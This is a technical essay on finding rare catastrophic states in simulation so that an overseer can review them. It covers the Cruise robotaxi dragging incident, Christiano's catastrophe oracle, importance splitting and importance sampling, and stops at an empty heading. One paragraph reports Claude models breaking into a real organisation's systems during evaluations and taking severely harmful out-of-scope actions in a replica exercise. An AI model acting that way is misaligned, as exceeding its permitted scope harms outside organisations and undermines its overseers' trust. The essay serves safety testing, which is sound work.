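# Finding rare catastrophic states for human review before an agent reaches them

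## Why rare catastrophic states must be searched for

Rare-failure search is a family of methods for testing an autonomous system in simulation, such as a driverless car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a software agent. The methods look for circumstances in which this *system under test* fails badly, but so rarely that ordinary testing would probably miss the failure. The *overseer* is the person or team who judges whether what the system did was catastrophic and decides what to do about it. Because nearly everything a mature system does is harmless and the overseer has little time, the methods must reach the bad states in a simulator before the system reaches them in the world, and narrow them down to a number that a person can review.

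On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, traces this last movement to the software that classifies collisions. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to clear the lane, when it should have stayed where it was. The recall covered software dating back to October 2021.

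Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this fault once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Two weeks after the crash, Fortune (2023) quoted a company spokeswoman on the safety record of its cars "over 5 million miles". At the estimated rate, 5 million miles would contain 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions on average, so the chance of at least one is between about 5% and 39%. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running extensive simulations to produce its estimate. It could in principle have run those simulations a year earlier, but the hard part is knowing what to simulate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a study of the external investigation that Cruise commissioned, notes that staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through an impact like this one. A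 team that writes its test scenarios by hand would probably leave out such a scenario.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run, from the start to a failure or a safe end. For the robotaxi, a state includes the positions and speeds of the car, the pedestrian and the other driver. A *disturbance* is anything random that the environment does to the system, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or another driver's failure to brake. The *disturbance model*, written p, is a probability distribution over sequences of disturbances. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data, and an error in it biases every probability they compute from it. The *failure event* is the set of states that count as failure, and a *catastrophe* is a failure that must not happen even once.

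### Learning with catastrophes

A machine learning system normally improves by making mistakes, so it is hard to require that it never make a catastrophic one. *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that first appeared in May 2016, describes a setting in which a learner might still meet that requirement. An agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers have an oracle who can tell them whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality-assurance analyst. The oracle can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including sequences that no real episode ever produced, so training can begin before the agent first acts in the world.

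During a real episode, nobody can consult the oracle, because an analyst has no time to review a proposed action. According to Koopman's timeline of the Cruise crash, the car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again, and the remote staff who connected within five seconds of the impact found it already pulling over. If a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm has failed. Christiano therefore rates an algorithm by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward assuming none occurs.

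The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that the designers had a right to expect it to handle them. Drop the requirement of a bad decision, and the oracle would condemn an agent for crashes that no driver could have prevented. Drop the requirement of plausibility, and a tester could convict any agent at all by feeding it camera images of an empty road while it drove into a crowd. Neither requirement is easy to apply. A pedestrian flung out of the next lane is rare but surely plausible, and pulling over on top of her was a bad decision. The first impact is more arguable. The investigators whom Cruise hired stressed that it would not have happened without the other driver. Koopman replies that the car could have avoided touching her altogether by braking as she entered its lane, 0.78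 seconds before the impact. (A human oracle may also overlook harm in actions that look innocent, which is why Christiano wants people and AI systems to judge powerful agents together.)

If we could query the oracle without limit, we could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever a run produced a catastrophic transcript, we would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and restart the search. The real episode would begin only after a complete search found no catastrophes. If the agent is a competent learner, this loop ends, because the number of catastrophic transcripts added is at most the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

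Testing every possible environment is intractable. Even if an environment has only two possible moves at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of a hundred moves. Christiano calls this exponential search the big problem with the procedure. As a tractable substitute, he proposes an adversary, a second learner that acts as the environment and earns a reward whenever it provokes a catastrophe. If the adversary loses some fixed number of games in a row, the designers go ahead, hoping that the real environment is no better at provoking catastrophes. He saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

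The model also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments under the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called this assumption "somewhat strong". If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then for any observation the oracle would condemn, some environment produces it no matter how the agent behaves, so no policy is safe. Either the environment must be limited, or the oracle must judge the agent's actions as well as the outcomes. A commenter called rmoehn replied that Christiano's oracle does see actions, and that the requirement of a bad decision covers the point. Shah responded that this changes the goal, because the agent then learns to avoid only catastrophes that somebody could have foreseen. A working oracle must distinguish these from the rest, which he said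 the essay should have flagged. rmoehn agreed, and Shah's point seems correct.

### Three tasks for a search

Engineers who test cars and aircraft mostly limit the environment by assigning probabilities to disturbances. They allow almost any disturbance, however hostile, but require the probability of failure to be below some threshold rather than requiring "no catastrophe in any environment". This gives up the guarantee that Christiano wanted but makes the problem tractable, and for many physical systems a design that never fails isn't available anyway.

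Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sort the work into three tasks. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software interacts with machinery over time; testers treat it as a black box when they can run it but cannot usefully reason about its insides.) Write x for a sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the trajectory that the simulator returns when it applies x to the system, and ψ for the set of trajectories that satisfy the safety requirement. The tasks are then:

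- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the x that maximises p(x), subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Failure probability estimation: compute P = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where x comes from p and the bracket 1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not.

Falsification does not use p, and it determines whether the system can fail but not how often. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited portion of the failures that exist. Most-likely failure analysis finds the most probable failure, which is the hardest to dismiss as far-fetched. The *failure probability* P is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in a failure event, and Corso and colleagues regard it as the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification. *Algorithms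 for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that shares three authors with the survey, still treats falsification and failure probability estimation as the main forms of failure analysis by sampling.

All three tasks concern the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail: p(x)·1{f(x) ∉ ψ}/P. Samples from it would show an overseer failures in the proportions in which they would actually occur. Nobody can write it down directly, since P is unknown. It may also have several separate *failure modes*, which are groups of failures that come about in the same way. A car may have one mode at junctions and a different one in fog. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a curse of "sparsity", because failures are rare, and a curse of "multimodality", because they differ in kind.

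A search's *coverage* can mean the share of failure probability, failure modes or scenario space (the range of disturbances or states that the simulator can produce) that it has covered, so a claim about coverage is ambiguous without a unit. A search that has found one of ten failure modes may have found 99% of the failure probability if the other nine modes are rare enough, but whether that is sufficient depends on how severe those nine are.

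### A walk with a known failure probability

P is unknown for real systems, so it is hard to use them to judge how well a method works. A small random walk is a better test because its P can be calculated. A marker starts at 1 on a line numbered from 0 to 20. At each step it moves up by one with probability 1/3 and down by one with probability 2/3. Reaching 0 ends the run safely, and reaching 20 is a catastrophe. The position can represent how far a controller has drifted from its safe condition. The controller usually corrects the drift, but sometimes a disturbance makes it worse. The state is the position, a disturbance is one move up or down, and the disturbance model draws each move independently with the probabilities above.

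*State risk* is the probability that a run now in a given state will end in failure. Mathematicians call it the committor. Write h(i) for the state risk at position i. From i the marker goes to i + 1 or to i − 1, so

h(i) = ⅓·h(i + 1) + ⅔·h(i − 1), with h(0) = 0 and h(20) = 1.

Rearranging gives h(i + 1) − h(i) = 2·[h(i) − h(i − 1)]. Each step up therefore adds twice as much risk as the step before it. The increments run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, their sum up to position i is 2ⁱ − 1, and dividing by the total makes the risk at 20 equal to 1:

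h(i) = (2ⁱ − 1)/(2²⁰ − 1).

| Position | State risk | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.00000095 | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 1 in 34,000 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1 in 1,025 |
| 15 | 0.031 | 1 in 32 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |

The failure probability is the state risk at the start, 1/1,048,575, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Runs last three steps on average, and a typical run is uneventful.

The three tasks have different answers here. Falsification needs only one path that reaches 20 before 0. The most likely failure is nineteen moves up in a row, with probability (1/3)¹⁹, or about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is less than a thousandth of the total failure probability. The rest comes from an enormous number of paths that also move down, each less likely than the straight climb. An overseer who saw only the most likely failure would learn what a catastrophe can look like but would underestimate its frequency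 by a factor of about 1,100.

State risk can be high even where failure probability is low, which makes searching worthwhile. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic later recreated this kind of situation as a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that exercise, one model, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The exact ratio between the two figures means little, because they cover different mixtures of models and tasks and a replica may not draw out the same behaviour as the original. Still, a handful of runs started in the right state would have revealed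 behaviour that rarely appeared in tens of thousands of ordinary runs. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### What it costs to wait for a failure

*Plain Monte Carlo* runs the simulator on disturbances drawn from the disturbance model and estimates P as the fraction of runs that fail. The method is simple and the estimate is unbiased, but it takes a great deal of computation when failures are rare.

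The chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − P)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − P). For the walk, n is about 3.1 million. Ten thousand runs have less than a 1% chance of containing any failure.

Measuring P takes more than one observed failure. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of P, is √((1 − P)/(nP)), which is close to 1/√(nP) when P is small. Reducing it to 10% requires nP = 100, or a hundred observed failures, which takes about 10⁸ runs of the walk. A laptop can manage this for a three-step walk, but a driving simulator that needs a minute per run would take about two hundred years on one machine. Even the 3.1 million runs for a probable first failure would take six years. If an overseer had to read every transcript from those 3.1 million runs, at a minute each, the reading would take about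 52,000 hours, or 26 working years, and might find one catastrophe.

A clean record does put an upper limit on the failure probability. By the *rule of three*, if n runs contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit is 3/n. Setting the probability of n clean runs, (1 − P)ⁿ, to 0.05 and solving for P gives almost exactly this value once n exceeds about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. For the walk, ten thousand clean runs give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is correct but about 315 times the true value. For the robotaxi, even 5 million miles without the pull-over fault would only have ruled out a rate above one event per 1.7 million miles, which is six times the highest rate in Cruise's own range.

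*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) applies the same reasoning to New York's taxis, which had seven critical crashes (death or serious injury) over roughly 941 million miles in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does at least as well, a developer would have to drive it about 400 million miles, three times that distance, without a critical crash. After 122.8 million miles without one, the confidence would be only 60%. The paper calls these distances optimistic because they assume that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently and at random. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the software.

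The rule of three gives about the tightest bound that a clean record allows. Corso and colleagues also give a bound for the case of no observed failures, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. Because this bound doesn't take advantage of the rarity of failures, it requires about 1.8 trillion clean runs instead of three million for a threshold of one in a million at the same confidence. A better choice of statistics can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but not below the millions as long as the runs come from p and we record only whether each one failed.

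### From simulator to remedy

Finding such a failure in advance starts with a simulator and a disturbance model. What the simulator must do depends on the search method. According to Corso and colleagues, a general-purpose optimiser needs only a score for each complete sequence of disturbances. Methods borrowed from robot path planning grow a tree of partial runs, so they need to read the simulator's state and either replay part of a run exactly or restart from a chosen point. Reinforcement learning, in which the searcher learns a policy for choosing disturbances by trial and error, can often work with a simulator that only resets and steps forward. Falsification, which just looks for a failure, can do without the disturbance model, but any claim about likelihood requires one.

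Testers next define a *danger score*, a computable number that measures how close a run came to failure. For collisions, this is usually the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two vehicles during the run. For requirements written in a formal logic, such as "two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once", testers can compute the margin by which a trajectory satisfied the requirement. A negative margin means a violation.

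The walk shows why this helps. If we record only whether each of a thousand runs failed, we will very likely get a thousand identical answers. A search then has no reason to prefer one run to another and can only draw another thousand blindly. Suppose we instead record the highest position each run reached, which gives its miss distance from 20. A run from 1 reaches position k with probability 1/(2ᵏ − 1), so of the thousand runs, about 330 reach position 2, about 30 reach position 5, and about one reaches position 10. That last run did not fail, but from position 10 the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,025, about a thousand times higher than at the start. The score therefore ranks the safe runs, and a search can concentrate on those that came closest to failure.

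The ideal danger score would be state risk. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) describes it as the optimal score for one widely used search method, but points out that state risk is the probability of the rare event given the current state, so anyone who could compute it would not need the search. Substitutes such as the distance between cars can mislead. Two cars in neighbouring lanes can pass safely within a metre of each other, while a car closing fast on a stopped lorry may already be unable to avoid a crash at forty metres. In the walk, position ranks the states in exactly the same order as state risk, but most real problems lack such a reliable substitute.

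The search then uses a limited number of simulator runs, steering towards disturbances that score as more dangerous. It may return thousands of failures and near-failures, most of them small variations on each other. The selection step has to reduce these to a few, which requires a measure of how similar two failures are and, preferably, an estimate of how likely each one is. Otherwise, an overseer may read fifty versions of one failure mode and none of another.

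To apply Christiano's two requirements, the overseer has to see what the system observed, what it did, and what else it could have done at the time, not just the moment of impact. The probability of the disturbances helps the overseer judge plausibility but cannot settle it, because the robotaxi should have coped with the pedestrian even though that disturbance was improbable.

A remedy may be more training on the catastrophic transcript, a change to the code, or a limit on where the system operates. Cruise updated its collision software, reported that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October, and installed it first on its supervised test fleet. A fix for one trajectory may not fix similar trajectories in the same failure mode, or may create a new failure mode elsewhere. The repaired system has its own failure probability and has to be tested as a new system, which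 is why Christiano's procedure restarts the search after every catastrophic transcript it finds.

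## Importance splitting

Importance splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The tester sets nested levels of the danger score leading up to failure, such as "the cars came within 20 metres", "within 10 metres" and "within 5 metres", and starts N trajectories under the ordinary disturbance model. The tester discards those that end safely without reaching the first level, copies the others at the moment they crossed it to bring the total back to N, and continues each copy from there with fresh disturbances. The tester repeats this at each level until the last, which is the failure itself.

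Write pₖ for the probability that a run which has reached level k − 1 also reaches level k before it ends safely. No run can fail without crossing every level, so with m levels

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ.

If Rₖ of the N trajectories in stage k succeed, Rₖ/N estimates pₖ, and the product of these fractions estimates P. Each stage starts from states that the previous stage produced, so the fractions are not independent, but L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, show that the product is unbiased all the same. If we treat the stages as independent, the relative variance (the square of the standard error as a fraction of P) is approximately

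Σ (1 − pₖ)/(N·pₖ).

This is the plain Monte Carlo formula applied once per stage. Each pₖ might be a half or a tenth, so each term is small even with a modest N.

### The walk in nineteen stages

With a level at every integer from 2 to 20, the marker moves from position k − 1 to k before hitting 0 with probability pₖ = (2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 1/3, 3/7, 7/15 and so on towards 1/2. The terms (1 − pₖ)/pₖ fall from 2 towards 1 and add up to about 20.6. A 10% relative error means a relative variance of 0.01, so N must be about 20.6/0.01 = 2,060, and the nineteen stages need about 39,000 path segments in total. The stages are independent here because the marker can enter each level in only one state.

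Comparing this number with the 10⁸ runs of plain Monte Carlo overstates the advantage of splitting, because a segment that starts high up takes a long time to fall back to 0. Segments average about 14 moves, while ordinary runs average three. Plain Monte Carlo therefore needs about 590 times as many simulated moves as splitting.

Fewer levels would mean fewer stages but more trajectories in each. L'Ecuyer and colleagues derive an optimum of pₖ = e⁻², about 0.135, on the assumption that every stage costs the same per trajectory. For the walk, that means about seven levels. They do reduce the number of segments, but the segments get longer and the total cost rises:

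| For a 10% relative error on the walk | Runs or segments | Simulated moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 105,000,000 | 315,000,000 |
| Splitting, a level at every integer | 39,000 | 530,000 |
| Splitting, levels at 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 20 | 32,000 | 690,000 |

Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures get rarer. Moving the catastrophe from 20 to 40 makes it about a million times less likely, so plain Monte Carlo needs about a million times as many runs. Splitting needs only four times as many segments, about 158,000.

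### From radiation shields to adaptive levels

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951 for physicists who wanted to know how much radiation gets through a shield. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes a passage of theirs in which a particle that enters a more important region becomes two particles, each with half the weight of the original so that the final count stays unbiased.

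Glasserman and colleagues show that when each crossing produces a fixed number of copies, that number should be about 1/pₖ, so that on average one copy reaches the next level. On the walk, splitting every run in two at each integer produces an average of 0.25 arrivals at 20 per initial run, while splitting in three produces about 370, nearly all of them close relatives. Since nobody knows pₖ beforehand, L'Ecuyer and colleagues usually prefer to fix N at each stage, as in the calculation above, and make however many copies that takes.

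RESTART, which Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano introduced in 1991 and applied to telecommunication networks, reduces the time wasted on runs that drift back to safety. A run splits every time it crosses a level upwards, including levels it has crossed before. One of the copies counts as the original and continues even if it falls back below that level. The algorithm kills any other copy as soon as it falls below the level where it was created. This saves work, but the copies share more of their history, which can increase the variance. L'Ecuyer and colleagues found that neither version is always better.

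Structural engineers developed a version of this idea called subset simulation. *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) concerns structures such as a five-storey building in an earthquake. A tester can draw the entire ground motion in advance as one long list x of random numbers, which then determines the building's response. Copying x would only reproduce the same response, so subset simulation uses Markov chain moves instead. The tester starts with an x that reached the current level and proposes a small change to it. The tester accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis rule, which keeps the samples distributed according to p, and also rejects it if the new run falls short of the level. After a rejection, the old x counts again. Many such moves give new disturbance sequences from p restricted to the runs that reach the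 level. For the walk, x would be the list of the marker's moves, and a proposal might reverse one of them. Reversing the first move always sends the marker to 0, so the tester would reject that proposal every time. Each Markov chain move requires a complete new run, and the similarity between successive samples makes every pₖ harder to estimate.

In all these versions somebody has to choose the levels. One earlier answer was a trial run, on which Marnix Garvels advised spending about 10% of the effort. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, found a way to choose levels during the search itself:

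1. Run n trajectories to the end and record the highest score that each one reached.
2. Sort these scores and set the first level at a sample quantile, so that k trajectories lie above it. With k = n/2, the level is the median.
3. Keep those k trajectories. Restart the other n − k from the new level.
4. Repeat until the quantile passes the failure threshold. If this took M levels and a fraction r of the last sample failed, the estimate is r·(k/n)ᴹ.

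They tried it on a continuous relative of our walk, which starts at 1, drifts towards 0 and fails at 12 with probability 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 20,000 trajectories the error was about 5%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 trillion runs for a standard error of that size. Sorting adds only a little to the cost. In a later paper, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014), they proved that with many trajectories the adaptive method is as precise as fixed levels in the best possible places. (They also treat subset simulation and multilevel splitting as two names for one method.)

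The quantile version has a small bias. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) analyses an unbiased version, which removes only the trajectory with the lowest best score at each step. It replaces that trajectory with a copy of another, restarted from the point where the other first passed the removed trajectory's best score. If J replacements bring all N trajectories to failure, the estimated probability of failure is (1 − 1/N)ᴶ. The theory assumes that two trajectories never tie for the lowest best score. On the walk, hundreds would tie, and removing them all at once would bring back a level at every integer.

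### What a poor level function does

The walk is an easy case because each level has one entry state. In a driving simulator, two runs may both enter the level "within 10 metres", one while braking gently and the other while closing at motorway speed. Suppose r runs have entered a level and we make c copies of each. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002), in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, give the variance of the next fraction as

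[p(1 − p) + (c − 1)·V]/(r·c),

where p is the average chance of reaching the next level and V measures how much this chance varies from one entry state to another. As c grows, the expression approaches V/r. More copies therefore don't help beyond a certain point, and only more ancestors do. V is zero if every state on a level is equally likely to reach the next, and it is zero at every level if the levels follow state risk. This is why state risk is the ideal level function, or any function that ranks states in the same order.

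Even with a perfect ranking, the segments in later stages descend from fewer and fewer of the original runs. On the walk, about 1,000 segments reach 20 in the last stage, but they descend from only about 160 of the 2,060 runs in the first. This doesn't harm the estimate here, because all runs at a given position have the same chance of reaching 20. With a poor ranking, the few original runs that still have descendants may all be ones that ranked high but were unlikely to lead to the target state.

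For example, suppose the walk has a hidden fault. In one of every 200 runs, a sensor sticks before the first move. The marker then stays at 1 until the run ends safely or, in one of every 1,000 such runs, until it jumps directly to 20. The stuck sensor therefore causes failure with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶, about five times as often as the ordinary climb does. About ten of the 2,060 first-stage runs will have a stuck sensor. Their state risk is 1 in 1,000, as high as at position 10, but their score is 1, so the search discards them along with the harmless runs and never tries them again.

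In 99 searches out of 100, no stuck run jumps in the first stage, and splitting gives an estimate of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 10%, when the true figure is six times higher. In the other one, a run does jump, and the estimate is around 5 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, but a team that runs it once will usually get the low estimate. Repeating the search is unlikely to reveal the problem, since five searches would all give the low estimate about 95% of the time.

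L'Ecuyer and colleagues discuss a well-known case of the same problem, in which customers pass through two queues in turn and failure means that the second queue overflows. The obvious score is the length of the second queue, but splitting on it can have a larger variance than no splitting at all when the first queue is the bottleneck. In that case, most overflows begin with many customers building up in the first queue and then moving into the second. The obvious score instead favours runs in which the first queue stays short, and these nearly always empty out before an overflow. In an example where the second queue was the slower one and the failure probability was 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, a better score, which counted the steps still needed to reach overflow, cut the variance per run by a factor of about ten million.

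Subset simulation has the same weakness. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) describes a problem with two random inputs in which the danger score at first rises fastest in a direction that leads away from the most likely failures. The samples move in that direction and stop once they reach some failures, so the method severely underestimates the failure probability, which was estimated at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ using 10⁸ plain samples. According to *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation of the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, some shapes of the failure boundary can stop the method from converging on the true probability.

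If the score were exactly the state risk, the fraction of runs that get from one level to the next would equal the ratio of the two levels' scores. As a partial check on the score, *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) tracks the gap between that fraction and the ratio during the search. A constant gap suggests that the score ranks states correctly but labels the levels wrongly, while a gap that keeps changing is an early sign of a bad ranking. The check can only use runs that the search has kept, so it would probably miss the stuck sensor.

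Some failures have no intermediate levels for splitting to use. *Efficient Splitting-Based Rare Event Simulation Algorithms for Heavy-Tailed Sums* (Blanchet and Shi, 2013) studies sums of random quantities in which a single huge term usually causes the failure. Until that term arrives, a run that is about to fail looks like any other, so there is no basis for choosing which runs to copy. The paper's method instead splits within the disturbance, building up the size of each term in stages and copying the draws that are already large. A pedestrian suddenly appearing in a robotaxi's lane may be a failure of this type, at least when the score is based on distance.

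### What the simulator must allow

Splitting by copying requires a simulator that can save its complete state mid-run and restart from it. With N fixed, the computer has to store the state of every run that reaches a level before it can decide how many copies to make, which may take a lot of memory. With a fixed number of copies, it can finish one family at a time and store at most one state per level. If a simulator can't save its state but can replay a run exactly, the tester can store the disturbances instead, replay them up to the crossing and draw new disturbances from there. This means simulating the first part of each run again for every copy.

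The saved state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, including the memory of the system under test, so positions and speeds may not be enough. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots and found that, for most of them, passing a manoeuvre from one state did not guarantee passing it from the intermediate states of the same manoeuvre. Restarting such an autopilot from positions and speeds alone could cause a failure that would not have happened in the original run, or miss one that would have.

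Importance splitting also requires some randomness after the restart. The controller can be deterministic as long as each copy receives its own wind or sensor noise. If the starting conditions determine the entire run, all copies are identical and copying is useless. The tester can then treat the starting conditions as x and use subset simulation, which needs neither saved states nor randomness during the run. Adding a little artificial noise at each restart also makes the copies differ, but it changes the disturbance model and therefore the probability that the search estimates.

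### The states along the way

Splitting produces a set of complete trajectories from the start to failure, which Cérou and colleagues use as an approximate sample from the failure distribution. It also saves states at every level, and the product of the fractions from all later stages estimates how dangerous a level is. For position 10 of the walk, ten stages remain, and the product of their fractions gives the state risk of about 1 in 1,000 with an error of 7%. When a level has many entry states, the product is only an average over them, and a particular state may be much safer or more dangerous.

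A reviewer can therefore look at a failure at several points before impact and see roughly where a safe ending stopped being likely. The tester can also restart the simulator from one of these points and have the system take a different action. If braking instead of swerving usually avoids the crash, that is good evidence that swerving was the bad decision Christiano's oracle has to identify.

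## Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling changes the probabilities of disturbances, whereas splitting keeps them and chooses which runs to continue. The tester draws complete runs from a *proposal distribution*, q, that makes dangerous disturbances common, then corrects the failure count for the difference between q and the original disturbance model, p. The simulator only has to accept disturbances that the tester chooses, and doesn't need to save or restore its state. The tester must be able to calculate how likely each sequence of disturbances is under both p and q.

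The correction is the *importance weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). A failure that q produces a thousand times as often as p does counts as a thousandth of a failure. To see why this works, write the failure probability as a sum over disturbance sequences, then multiply and divide each term by q(x):

P = Σ p(x)·1{f(x) ∉ ψ} = Σ q(x)·w(x)·1{f(x) ∉ ψ}.

The last expression is the average weight of runs drawn from q, with safe runs counting as zero. The estimate from n runs is therefore

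P̂ = (1/n)·Σ w(xᵢ)·1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}.

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failing sequence that p can. In practice, q must also produce each kind of failure often enough to appear in the sample. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues warn in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* that importance sampling can fail when the proposal covers the target poorly.

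The ideal proposal is the failure distribution, q*(x) = p(x)·1{f(x) ∉ ψ}/P. Every run drawn from it fails and has weight p(x)/q*(x) = P, so a single run would give P exactly. But the tester would have to know P to write q* down, so practical methods search for a proposal that is close to q* and easy to sample from.

### The walk with its odds swapped

Suppose we swap the walk's probabilities, so that the marker moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. Each up-move then multiplies a run's weight by (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and each down-move multiplies it by 2. Any path from 1 to 20 has nineteen more up-moves than down-moves, so every failing run has the same weight, 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of reaching 20 before 0 is now almost exactly one half. Multiplying that chance by the weight gives about 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the probability of failure in the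 original walk.

All failing runs have the same weight, so the only uncertainty is in how many runs fail. With n runs, the relative error is 1/√n, or 10% for 100 runs. These runs average 27 moves, for a total of 2,700 moves, compared with 530,000 for splitting and 315 million for plain Monte Carlo.

This saving depends on choosing the right odds. If the tester goes further and always moves the marker up, every run is the same straight climb, and the estimate is the probability of that one path, which is about 1,100 times too low. Every repetition gives the same number, so the apparent error is zero. The estimate is biased because this proposal can't produce paths with a down-move.

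### Fitting a proposal to the failures

In 1997 Reuven Rubinstein published an algorithm that adapts the proposal during the search so as to minimise the variance of the estimate. Two years later he replaced the variance with the cross-entropy, which is easier to minimise and gave the method its name.

The tester first picks a family of proposals q_v with adjustable parameters v. For the walk, v could be a single up-probability that applies at every position. The tester then looks for the v that brings q_v closest to the failure distribution q*, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E[ln q*(x) − ln q_v(x)], where x is drawn from q*. The first term doesn't depend on v, so the tester only has to maximise the average of ln q_v(x) over failures, which is maximum likelihood fitting with failures as the data.

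At the start there are no failures to fit, so the method begins with near-failures and works upwards. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the following procedure:

1. Draw N runs from the current proposal, which at first is p, and compute their danger scores.
2. Set a threshold that only the most dangerous fraction of the runs reaches, typically 1% to 10%. If this threshold lies beyond failure, use failure itself.
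3. Refit the proposal by choosing the v that maximises Σ w(xᵢ)·ln q_v(xᵢ) over the runs that reached the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold is failure.
5. Draw a larger sample from the final proposal and use it to estimate P.

The weights in step 3 keep p, restricted to dangerous runs, as the target of the fit. Without them, each round would exaggerate the previous proposal's biases.

De Boer and colleagues give the example of a network of five links with random lengths, where failure means that the shortest route through it is longer than 2. With 1,000 runs per round, the threshold rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. A last sample of 100,000 runs gave a probability of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a 3% error in about three seconds. Plain Monte Carlo took 100 million runs and nearly two hours to reach the same precision.

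On the walk, the refitted up-probability is the weighted number of up-moves divided by the weighted number of all moves, counting each run only until it first reaches the threshold. In a first round of 1,000 runs, about 143 reach position 3 and 67 reach position 4, so a 10% cut puts the threshold at 3. Runs that reach 3 take 2.57 moves on average, of which 2.29 are up, so the new up-probability is about 0.89. With this up-probability, 87.5% of runs reach failure at 20, so the second round's threshold is 20. The average failing run under p has 35 up-moves and 16 down-moves, so with an unlimited sample the second fit would be 35/51, or 0.69.

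With only 1,000 runs, the second fit is more likely to be around 0.78, because runs drawn with an up-probability of 0.89 climb too directly. Failing runs with twelve or more down-moves make up 64% of the failure probability, but this proposal produces one only about once in 1,600 runs. About half of all samples of 1,000 contain none, and an estimate of P from such a sample would average 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a third of the true value. When a sample does contain one, that run has an enormous weight. The variance of the estimate is infinite for any up-probability above about 0.74. A third round, starting from 0.78, should bring the fit close to 0.69.

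The fitted value is close to the one with the smallest variance, about 0.68, and using it requires only about five extra runs per hundred. Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein note that the two values tend to coincide as failures get rarer. If the catastrophe moves from 20 to 40, the cross-entropy value falls from 0.686 to 0.676, closer to the 2/3 given by swapping the odds.

### Degenerate weights and missing modes

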